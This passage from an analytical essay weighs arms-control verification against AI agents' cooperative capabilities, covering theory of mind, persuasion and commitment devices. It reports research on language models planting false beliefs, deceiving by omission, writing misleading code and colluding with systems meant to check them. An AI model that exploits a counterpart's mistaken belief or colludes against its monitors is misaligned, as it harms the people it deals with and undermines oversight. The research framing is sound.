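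Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, emphasise a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet military and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the end of the decade, the missiles were going into hardened silos, and analysts could tell the two programmes apart. The Soviet Union was also behind in numbers in 1964, which gave it another reason to reject the freeze. It is therefore hard to say how much better satellites contributed to the different outcomes.

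The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is better evidence for tools that reveal less. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America. Officials nicknamed the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a Kellogg's cereal plant to the Soviets. The CIA suggested dropping on-site inspections altogether.

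One Soviet factory was hard to inspect because it made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. Opening every canister at the gate would have exposed the permitted missile's design, so American engineers used an X-ray sensor to look through the closed canister and measure the second stage, where the two missiles differed. They explained the technique to Soviet experts, who continued to watch how the Americans used it and later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the agreed limit.

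In late 1983, after the first round of talks had broken down, the Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, for ways to monitor factory gates. It thus sought a verification tool when there was no agreement and no negotiations were in progress, much as the funding argument recommends. But the tool was not enough by itself. It also mattered that the Soviet political leadership had come to suspect that the generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganisation in their own forces.

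### The weapon matters as well as the tool

The same inspector may learn almost nothing at one site and far too much at another. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to two properties of the technology being limited.

Distinguishability, the ease of telling a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, depends on the technology's physical features, how developers build it, where and how they deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When distinguishability is low, a state needs closer monitoring to detect cheating.

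Integration, the breadth of a technology's military and civilian uses, tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to see one weapon is more likely to learn about other weapons or commercial secrets.

They examined 24 weapons technologies from the modern era. Some technologies changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes.

| Military use easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | Episodes | Outcome |
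|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles and on weapons in orbit |
| No | No | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but none in the other three |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Agreements in many cases, often checked by national intelligence or restricted visits |
| No | Yes | 5 | Almost no agreements; the exception, on biological weapons, had major verification problems |

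The main pattern is in the last row, which Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone. Monitoring there has to be intrusive, and intrusion does the most harm. The counts are less persuasive than the cases where a technology changed category, because Vaynman and Volpe judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves and consider five episodes neutral.

In the 1960s American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites supported much of the American and Soviet armed forces and a growing commercial sector. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that information disclosed in inspections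 could create an unacceptable risk.

Nuclear energy shows why low integration helps. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to tell which it is doing. But inspectors learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft from these visits. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their civilian nuclear programme, but did not warn of any wider military danger.

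### Satellites and inspectors compared

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) examines three factors in how monitoring technology changes the trade-off. Unilateral monitoring is what a state can observe without the other's consent. Demonstrable control is the ability to limit what a tool collects and to prove to the monitored state that the limit holds. Concealment is the monitored state's ability to hide violations or legitimate secrets.

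Satellites do well on unilateral monitoring because they photograph military bases with or without a treaty, so using the pictures to verify one creates no new danger for the state being photographed. Demonstrable control hardly matters, because the state operating the satellite doesn't need permission. A government can also publish commercial satellite images without revealing its own secret capabilities. By April 2021 nearly 1,000 very small satellites were operating, and militaries and space agencies owned only about nine percent of them.

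A state that knows what its rival's satellites can detect may give up on cheating, or it may learn where to hide violations. In 1979 American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secrets about US reconnaissance satellites, and leaders in Congress questioned whether the United States could still verify the second SALT treaty.

Satellites are well suited to verifying treaties, but they are a weaker precedent for funding verification. Using existing satellites to verify a treaty may add no harm, but paying for satellites with sharper images also improves military target lists. Intelligence services also had reason to build reconnaissance satellites with or without a treaty, so arms control probably made little difference to whether they existed.

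On-site inspectors can see what satellites cannot, including the inside of a building, but only with the host's consent. The host can decide when they arrive, which route they take and how long they stay. It can also confiscate their notes, but it cannot control where they look or make them forget what they saw. Vaynman contrasts them with a mounted camera, whose resolution and line of sight the two sides can agree on in advance. The Iraqi case suggests that a host can trust such a camera only if its own engineers can examine everything connected to it, because the secret antennas were reportedly inside the equipment that relayed UNSCOM's camera pictures.

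Such an examination has a drawback for the monitoring state, because it may reveal how advanced that state's technology is. Old, familiar instruments can therefore be better for verification than new ones. Vaynman sees an advantage in how well member states understand the methods of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system.

Better concealment can make a deal easier or harder to reach. A host that can cover unrelated equipment can admit inspectors at less risk, but if it can also hide violations, its rival will demand more access. In the invented example, if the rival came to need *t* = 0.9 instead of 0.7, the host would lose 4.05 even with the less leaky tool, and the deal would narrowly fail.

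### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

The problem is extreme for nuclear warheads. A treaty that limits them may require proof that an object is a real warhead, but measurements good enough to prove this can also reveal how the warhead works. Vaynman describes two lines of research on this problem.

An information barrier sits between the measuring instrument and the inspector. In a simple version, a detector inside a sealed unit records radiation from a closed container, and a basic computer compares the reading with an agreed standard. The inspector sees only a green or a red light. The detailed reading stays inside the unit, because a physicist might use it to work out parts of the design of the object in the container. The host needs to know that the unit stores and transmits nothing, and the inspector needs to know that the host has not rigged the light.

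A zero-knowledge check can confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. One way is to avoid recording the sensitive measurement at all. Suppose the inspectors accept one warhead as genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile, and the host presents a second. A neutron beam passes through each warhead onto a grid of counters. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach a particular counter, the host secretly sets that counter to 700 beforehand, and sets the others so that they should also finish at 1,000. If the second warhead matches the first, the inspectors read about 1,000 on every counter and don't learn how many neutrons passed through. A fake with a different structure leaves some counters too high or too low.

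The host could try to cheat by setting one grid to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two grids and the inspectors choose at random which one goes behind which warhead. Half the time, the grid made for the fake ends up behind the genuine warhead and gives the trick away. After five independent rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32. (The numbers are invented, and the example ignores random variation in the counts.)

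Both methods can confirm that an object is a warhead, but not that the host has no others hidden elsewhere. Some information cannot be filtered out. Inspectors who visit a base must know where it is, and their government could later use that location to bomb it. Filters may also protect less as analysis improves. Vaynman expects AI to make inspected states more nervous, because they will find it harder to judge what a rival could infer from even limited data.

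### Where the harm comes from

Not all verification technology is as low-risk as seismic monitoring. Satellites used to count missile silos for a treaty can also be used to locate targets for an attack, and inspectors can carry listening devices. Both satellites and inspections are dual-use by the test researchers apply to AI agents, which is whether a capability serves coercion as well as cooperation.

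Still, a filter for sensitive information may be harder to place in an AI agent that negotiates than in a verification tool. Verification tools do most of their harm by passing information to people, who then have to decide to use it. A filter, such as the X-ray sensor at the missile factory, can sometimes be placed between the measurement and the decision, and the inspected side can help design and check it. (Computer hardware that reports on AI development involves the same trade-off.) A negotiating agent may use what it infers about the other side to work out its offer, so blocking the sensitive inference could also remove the skill that made agreement possible.

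## Language models that model other people and agents

An agent that bargains has to work out what the other side believes, wants and knows. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and it belongs to the group of cooperative capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues call understanding. Most current agents run on large language models, which developers train first to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions. Developers did not set out to give these models a theory of mind, yet the models pass many of the tests that psychologists use to look for one in children. The contrast with a seismometer seems sharpest here, because an agent can use knowledge of what someone believes either to help them or to cheat them.

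### One false belief and two uses for it

The standard test is the false-belief task, which psychologists introduced in 1983. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. While he is away, somebody else moves it. The child passes if she expects him to look in the old place, which requires her to keep his belief separate from what she knows.

The same inference comes up in ordinary business. Suppose a farmer is driving a van of strawberries to a wholesaler's north depot when the wholesaler closes it and posts a notice, which the farmer doesn't see. The south depot is still open. The wholesaler's agent infers that the farmer believes the north depot is open and will keep driving there. If the agent messages him, he goes to the south depot and sells the load for £1,000. If it doesn't, he arrives at the closed depot with fruit that will spoil by evening, and the agent can offer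 him £600. The wholesaler then saves £400, and the farmer loses £400 plus the cost of the detour.

A test of whether the agent can infer the farmer's belief would give the same score in both cases. A test for lies might not distinguish them either, because the agent can profit without stating anything false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, including by omitting relevant truths. It surveys 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, for deceptive output. All 50 test whether a model makes things up, but only nine test for omission.

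### Planting true and false beliefs

In 2024 Thilo Hagendorff tested whether language models could use false beliefs as well as recognise them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes one of his scenarios, in which a burglar asks where to find a valuable object. To misdirect him, a model has to recognise that he will act on what he believes. Larger models such as GPT-4 could do this. The result was early evidence of a capability, but we can infer little from it about how often a model would deceive unprompted, and most people would approve of lying to a burglar.

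Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, compared honest and deceptive uses of the skill in the same models. They placed each model in a simulated building, such as a hotel or a hospital, where characters believe only what they have seen. The model had to reach a goal by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, one goal was for Olivia to believe that a laptop was in the break room when it was in reception. The model could do this by putting Olivia and the laptop in the break room, sending her to the cafeteria and then moving the laptop to reception. To give her a true belief, the model only had to let her see where the laptop was. Some goals concerned what one character believed about another's beliefs.

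There were 600 tasks, of which 440 involved at least one false belief. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a quiz, in which the model read a finished story and answered questions about who believed what. Forty people recruited online did the acting version with a click-and-drag display, after passing two practice tasks. These are the success rates on the 440 false-belief tasks, calculated from the published counts and comparisons:

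| Participant | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | not tested | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

All the models, and the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimated odds of reaching a false-belief goal were about a sixth of those for a true-belief goal. Slater and colleagues regard this as a positive sign for safety. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, so it may not last as models improve.

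Whether someone causes a true or a false belief is also only a loose guide to whether they are helping or harming. Someone planning a surprise party causes a false belief, and a blackmailer wants his victim to believe something true. The goals in the experiment had no motives attached, and Slater and colleagues say their results give no evidence about when a model would choose to deceive.

### When a high score misleads

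Many of the early results came from quizzes, which a model can do well on for the wrong reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the classic false-belief stories are widely available online with their answers, so most models have probably seen them in training. Researchers responded by writing new questions. Keller and Eisenmann report that on one such set, GPT-4 scored above chance but about 10 percentage points below people on every task.

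Small changes to a familiar story can also expose a weakness. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often still attributed the false belief in the altered version. Later work traced many of these errors to poor knowledge of the physical world. Models corrected many of them when told that people can see through a transparent bag. The failures are therefore weaker evidence that models lack theory of mind, although an agent that doesn't recognize what people can see will still make mistakes about their beliefs.

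Slater and colleagues' results also suggest caution about newer models. The capable models' success rates varied more between settings than people's did, although the tasks had the same structure across settings such as a hotel and a military base. GPT-5's quiz results also poorly predicted whether it would succeed by acting. It passed 62 of the false-belief tasks only as a quiz and 74 only by acting. Using the quiz to certify what GPT-5 could do with people's beliefs would therefore have given the wrong result on those 136 tasks, almost a third of the total.

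### Persuasion with little theory of mind

In the simulated building, the characters obey instructions and the model knows everything they have seen. With real counterparts, an agent first has to find out what they know and want. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, does this.

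In one persuasion game, a persuader wants a target to choose proposal A out of three. The target lacks four of the nine relevant facts and so starts out preferring C. With all nine it would choose B. It will choose A only if it learns two particular facts and not the ones that favour B. The persuader therefore has to know what the target has heard and what it values. In half of the games the persuader could see this information, and in the other half it had to ask the target.

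The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always picked the best proposal based on the facts it had. When o3 could see the target's beliefs and values, it succeeded in 65 percent of games, compared with 22 percent for people. When o3 had to find them out, it succeeded in 6 percent, no better than chance, compared with 29 percent for people. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

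The weakness hardly mattered when the targets were people. When people played the target with assigned values, o3 succeeded in 51 percent of the games with hidden information and human persuaders in 34 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. With visible information, the figures were 66 and 35 percent. People volunteered what they knew and wanted, so o3 rarely had to ask. In a third experiment, targets acted on their own values, and o3 again matched or beat human persuaders. Moore and colleagues had to exclude more than half of the games in both experiments with human targets, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

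The game also shows that one act of persuasion can both help and harm the same person. Sometimes A was better than C for both the target and the persuader. In the games with assigned values, human targets chose better than the program would have on the same information 19 percent of the time, and almost never chose worse. But a target persuaded to choose A still missed B, the best option given all the facts.

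*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on a much larger scale, with 18,978 conversations and models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

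The advantage seems to have come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

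AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over a neutral chat, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. But five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's influence on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

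Neither Moore and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues show that theory of mind made the AI persuasive. Moore and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can influence people while understanding them rather poorly. For a funder, research that improves theory of mind may therefore add less to persuasion than critics fear, and withholding it would not prevent persuasion.

### Inference and action in one system

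In Slater and colleagues' task, the same model infers what Olivia believes and decides whom to send out of the room, whereas officials decide how to act on a seismometer's readings.

The two steps can be separated to some extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 81 percent of the false-belief quizzes correctly but could produce only 48 percent of the same beliefs by acting. A developer could offer a model like this as an adviser that reports what a counterpart probably believes and leaves the decision to a person, which would turn the skill back into something like an instrument. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) also describes studies in which researchers used a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read a model's representation of somebody's beliefs directly from its internal activity. In theory, a principal could inspect such readings before an agent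 acts.

But the gap between answering and acting had closed for GPT-5. An agent that has to wait for a person also loses much of the speed that makes it attractive. How much an agent differs from a sensor therefore depends partly on how developers build it, and they have a commercial incentive to let it act.

### How much comes with general ability

If theory of mind improves whenever models improve, nobody can promote it separately, and a grant for it may change little. Some evidence fits this view. Success on false-belief goals rose from almost nothing for two older, smaller models to 80 percent for GPT-5, and Slater and colleagues conclude that the skill improves along with general progress. Keller and Eisenmann report that larger models also did better on theory-of-mind questions written from scratch.

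*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models integrate theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means in context. For example, a model that takes "it's cold in here" as a request to close the window has to infer what the speaker wants. This suggests that any company that wants a model to follow ordinary conversation has a reason to develop some theory of mind in it.

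Strategic behaviour seems to depend less on general ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes from the benchmark literature that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor standard improvements in reasoning reliably help. Two drivers who each wait for the other to go first, for example, are willing to cooperate but fail to coordinate. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 had the same difficulty with hidden information as o1, an earlier and less advanced model.

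Targeted training can improve social behaviour. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated a simplified New York in which 150 travellers tried to reach destinations while 100 other agents tried to persuade them to take routes past billboards. The agents could not see which group the others belonged to. All ran on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Over ten rounds, Sinha and colleagues trained both groups on examples of good and bad behaviour from earlier rounds. The share of travellers who reached their destination rose from 46 to 57 percent, and travellers became more willing to follow good advice from one another.

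A funder can therefore probably add little to models' ability to recognise false beliefs, since companies' models already do this fairly well. Funding could help more with coordination or with asking the right questions. But these skills also have harmful uses. If o3 learned to find out what people know and want before it spoke, it would become a better mediator and probably a better manipulator too. It is easier to train a skill separately from other skills than to train only its helpful use.

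### Removing the skill or limiting its use

The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory measured one stage of a missile and left the rest hidden. A comparable limit on an AI agent would let it use theory of mind to inform people but not to exploit them.

Researchers can adjust a model's theory of mind to some extent. In studies that Nguyen reviews, they used linear probes to read and alter a model's internal activity, and altering it significantly changed the model's performance on questions about false beliefs. Nguyen proposes future research on several ways to reduce the danger of theory of mind while keeping the useful part, including unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge or abilities. But changing a model's scores on false-belief questions falls far short of removing one use of theory of mind while preserving another.

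In the strawberry example, an agent that cannot represent the farmer's mistake can neither exploit it nor warn him. Partly weakening an agent's theory of mind might still impair deception more than honest communication. Slater and colleagues argue that creating false beliefs requires more theory of mind, because the agent has to control what someone sees, whereas creating true beliefs requires no concealment. However, they did not test this by weakening a model. An agent such as o3 might also remain persuasive with a reduced theory of mind, since it could still overwhelm people with arguments.

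Limits on what an agent sends are easier to impose than limits on what it infers. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the length and speed of the AI's messages, they removed its advantage over the coached debaters without changing the model. A messaging platform could impose the same limits. But the restrictions also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points, and they work only if whoever runs the agent or the platform applies them. Soviet experts could watch how the Americans used the X-ray sensor, but someone who receives a message from another company's agent usually can't watch how that agent is run.

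### Better understanding as a defence

A good reply to these worries is that many conflicts begin with a misreading, and an agent that understands the other side better should misread it less often. A state's agent might recognise that a rival's troop movement is an exercise, or that a blunt message was written in haste and isn't a threat. Lies should also be easier to detect, because an agent that can represent another's aims can consider why it is being told something.

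The argument about accidental conflict is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Nguyen cites simulated war games in which many language models escalated unpredictably, sometimes to nuclear strikes, and warns that agents with advanced theory of mind might escalate beyond human control. The same result could support the opposite conclusion. By Nguyen's own account, models at the time had limited and fragile theory of mind, and they might have escalated less if they had understood their opponents better. Settling this would require an experiment that varies theory of mind and holds the rest of the game fixed.

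The results on exposing deception are more discouraging. Training helped in the simulated New York, but even in the best round, 71 percent of travellers passed a billboard at some point. That was the eighth round, while the most travellers reached their destinations in the tenth, so the safest agents were not the most successful. Travellers rejected more than 90 percent of direct suggestions to visit a billboard, yet most ended up at one later. The measure includes any visits that nobody prompted. An experiment with one small model is also weak evidence about stronger ones.

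People did little better at spotting falsehoods. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

A simple calculation shows what one would need to know to compare the benefit with the harm. Suppose a fraction *q* of an agent's attempts to change beliefs are deceptive. An improvement in skill raises the success rate of honest attempts by *h* and of deceptive attempts by *m*. Each honest success is worth *B* to the other party, and each deceptive one costs it *C*. The improvement helps other parties on balance if

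(1 − *q*)*hB* > *qmC*

The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on false-belief goals gives an *m* of 0.32. If *h* is 0.1 (an invented figure) and *B* equals *C*, the improvement does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 24 percent of attempts are deceptive. If a successful deception does ten times as much harm as an honest success does good, the limit falls to 3 percent. Slater and colleagues' experiment bears on *h* and *m*, but *q* is a propensity that depends on the principals as much as on the models. None of the experiments described here measures *q* in real use, so they do not show whether the benefit or the harm is larger.

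Better defences on the other side would reduce *m*, and Dafoe and colleagues expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out in this way when everyone makes them. But a person dealing with an agent does not get better at resisting it with each new model, unless their own agent advises them. Even then, equal access may not be enough, because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies that build the most persuasive systems could decide which positions their models will argue for, and so favour one side even when both use the same model. Users of a commercial model cannot easily check whether it argues as hard for them as for their opponents, whereas signatories of the test ban can check the CTBTO's analysis against the shared data.

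## Commitment devices: promises and threats by the same means

Two parties can understand each other perfectly and still fail to make a deal because neither can rely on the other's word. For example, a farmer may refuse to plant a special crop for a single buyer because the buyer could go back on the agreed price at harvest. A commitment device visibly binds a party in advance, which can make its threats believable as well as its promises.

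### How an agent can bind itself

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish soft devices, which change a party's incentives, from hard ones, which remove some of its options. A penalty for late delivery is a soft device, and an invading army that burns its own boats is using a hard one. A commitment can also be unconditional or depend on what the other side does. Unconditional commitments are easier to make, but they do not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other side can exploit a player who is bound to cooperate whatever happens.

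An agent can stake its reputation on keeping its word, since it would lose future deals by breaking it. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, doubt that this will work well for AI agents, because an owner can shut one down and start another at will. Agents can also delegate a decision to a third party that both sides trust, or sign a contract that penalises whoever breaks it. Some software can enforce an agreement without a court. For instance, a smart contract is a program that makes a payment when a stated condition is met.

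AI agents also have an option that people lack. An agent is a program, so its counterpart could in principle read the program and see what it will do.

### Programs that read each other's code

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the players are self-interested and meet only once, both defect and get 1 each.

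*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game by letting each player submit a program instead of a move. Because a computer can compare the programs' texts as well as run them, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both do so, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. The joint payoff rises from 2 to 6.

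The pair is a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by replacing only its own program. If one player submitted any other text, the comparison would fail, the opponent's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1. The result does not depend on a court or on future dealings between the players.

Tennenholtz's general theorem is less reassuring, because it shows that program equilibria can produce any achievable outcome, however unequal, that gives every player at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the most it can secure when the others do their best to hold it down, which in this game is 1. The shared text might tell the first player to defect 60 percent of the time and the second always to cooperate, and tell both to defect if the texts differ. The first player then averages 4.2 and the second 1.2. The second player has no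 reason to switch texts, because it would then get at most 1. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar result for conditional commitments in two-person games generally.

Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other. Researchers have proposed two repairs:

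- A program can search for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defect if it finds none within a set length. This looks circular when two such programs meet, but if the permitted length is large enough, both find the proof and cooperate.
- A program can cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other for ever.

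Proofs may not be feasible for current agents, because, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes, it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. An agent may know only that its counterpart runs on the same model, or may be able to question it without seeing how it works. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models such partial knowledge and finds that more transparency supports more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper treats this as a possible danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other might cooperate too.

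### Language models as programmers

Language models can avoid the problem of unreadable networks by writing short programs to play for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could read such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, even after they removed comments and descriptive class names.

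Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each match lasted ten rounds, and between matches each agent could inspect its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

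The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead. They took some advantage of the cooperative agents but did not substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulation where the more successful types spread, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers displaced both.

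These results show that models can write strategies that respond to an opponent's code. They are weaker evidence that reading code sustains cooperation, because the ability to retaliate during a ten-round match can also sustain it. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and later relied more on what the opponent had done. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple reciprocity, which is common in the literature the models probably saw in training.

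### A lone commitment in a bargain over 10

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the matching program helps both sides. In a bargain, a different commitment can help one side at the other's expense, or hurt both. Suppose two agents have to divide 10, and without commitments they split it 5 and 5. If one of them has a device that makes it unable to accept less than 9, the other gets 1 by agreeing and nothing by refusing, so it agrees. If both have bound themselves to demand 9, no division satisfies them and both get nothing.

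| | Second agent does not commit | Second agent commits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent does not commit | 5 and 5 | 1 and 9 |
| First agent commits | 9 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

If both sides have the device and choose at the same moment, each has to guess what the other will do. Let *q* be the probability that the other side commits. On average, committing then brings 9(1 − *q*), and not committing brings 5(1 − *q*) + *q* = 5 − 4*q*.

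In a symmetric equilibrium both agents commit with the same probability. That probability cannot be 0, because a lone committer gains, and it cannot be 1, because giving way to a committed opponent is better than getting nothing. The agents must therefore be indifferent between the two choices:

9 − 9*q* = 5 − 4*q*

This gives *q* = 0.8. Each agent expects 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the joint payoff falls from 10 to 3.6. The loss comes from the 64 percent of cases in which both commit and neither gets anything.

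There are also two equilibria in which only one side commits. That side gets 9, the other gets 1, and nothing is wasted. But each agent would rather be the one that commits, so each has a reason to bind itself first, perhaps before it knows much about the other.

The damage depends on how much the device lets its user demand. For a demand *D* between 5 and 10, the same calculation gives *q* = (*D* − 5)/5 and a joint payoff of 10(1 − *q*²). If the agents can demand only 6, each commits with probability 0.2 and the joint payoff is 9.6.

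*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports experiments in which coercion between language models had smaller and less consistent effects than persuasion or deception. In one setting, an agent that used coercion got the slot it wanted in 53.5 percent of runs, but 44.7 percent of runs ended without a deal. The agent rarely relied on threats alone, so it is hard to tell how much the threats contributed. A threat in a message also doesn't bind the sender, and a binding threat might succeed more often or cause more negotiations to break down.

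### What a sensor leaves unchanged

A sensor would not change the bargain over 10, because both agents already know everything about it. When information is missing, as in a nuclear test ban, a seismometer raises the probability of detection in the compliance condition without adding a new threat, whereas a commitment device adds one because it lets an agent make a demand it cannot take back.

A sensor also leaves the decision to officials, whereas a commitment device works by taking a later decision away from its user. If an agent has bound itself to demand 9 and the amount to be divided turns out to be 8, there is no deal, even though both sides would have gained from one.

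For the same reason, a commitment device is hard to withdraw. A country that hosts a seismic station can stop sending data, but a commitment that its user can cancel at will persuades nobody, so designers have to build in limits beforehand, such as an expiry date or a maximum demand. The calculation for a demand of 6 suggests that a low maximum would prevent most of the harm.

### Do gains in coercion cancel out?

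Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that commitment can be used for threats as well as promises. They give three arguments for their hypothesis that broad gains in cooperative competence are still beneficial on balance.

Dafoe and colleagues first argue that cooperation, by definition, benefits those who take part. Harm to outsiders is a secondary effect, and they think the direct benefit will often be larger if many people share in the gains. Next, they argue that gains in coercive skill cancel out, as when two chess players both train and keep roughly the same balance of skill. Finally, they point to history, where larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, from single cells to organisms and from tribes to states. But that record is better evidence of which structures survive than of how well the people in or around them live.

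The cancelling argument works for some skills. For example, a haggling skill might move 2 of the 10 to whoever has it. The split is 7 and 3 if only one agent has the skill, but returns to 5 and 5 if both do.

The argument fails for the commitment device in the symmetric equilibrium. The two agents' advantages cancel out, but each now expects a payoff of 1.8 instead of 5.

This does not refute Dafoe and colleagues, who say their argument applies best to coercion that transfers wealth without destroying any. But the example shows how hard it can be to tell in advance which kind of coercion a device will support. When only one agent has the device, it takes 4 from the other side and nothing is wasted. The device becomes destructive only when both sides have it, as they would under the broad distribution that the hypothesis requires.

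For destructive capabilities, Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence, observing that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive towards each other. Deterrence requires each side to make its response depend on what the other does, which is impossible if both commit blindly at the same moment. Programs that read each other could respond this way. Each agent could submit a program that makes no demand if the two programs' texts match and otherwise demands 9. Two such programs would split the 10 equally, and an agent that submitted anything else would get at most 1. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible if agents become able to make conditional commitments than if they only become able to bind themselves to a demand.

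The effect of commitment also depends on which situations agents meet. In the two worked examples, commitment adds 4 to the joint payoff of each Prisoner's Dilemma and subtracts 6.4 from that of each bargain, so agents would gain on average only if more than about 62 percent of their encounters were Prisoner's Dilemmas. That figure means little because the stakes are invented, but a funder who relies on the hypothesis is assuming that Prisoner's Dilemmas are common enough in practice.

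### Devices that need both sides' consent

Dafoe and colleagues suggest, in the form of a question, that multilateral commitment devices may favour cooperation more than unilateral ones. A multilateral device, such as a legal contract, takes effect only if all parties agree to it. In the bargain over 10, an agent that can get 5 without a contract would not sign one that gives the other side 9.

Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma would sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other 3. If the other player cooperates, defecting would then earn 2 instead of 5, less than the 3 from cooperating. If the other player defects, cooperating would earn 3 instead of 0, more than the 1 from defecting. Each player would therefore do better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

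Language models do use such arrangements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which individual and collective interests conflict. When the models played once with no added mechanism, they defected throughout. The study then added four mechanisms in turn: repeated play with the same partner, a visible record of past behaviour, contracts for payments between players, and a mediator that plays on behalf of those who delegate to it. The mediator announces its plan in advance, for example to cooperate for both players if both delegate and to defect for a player who delegates alone.

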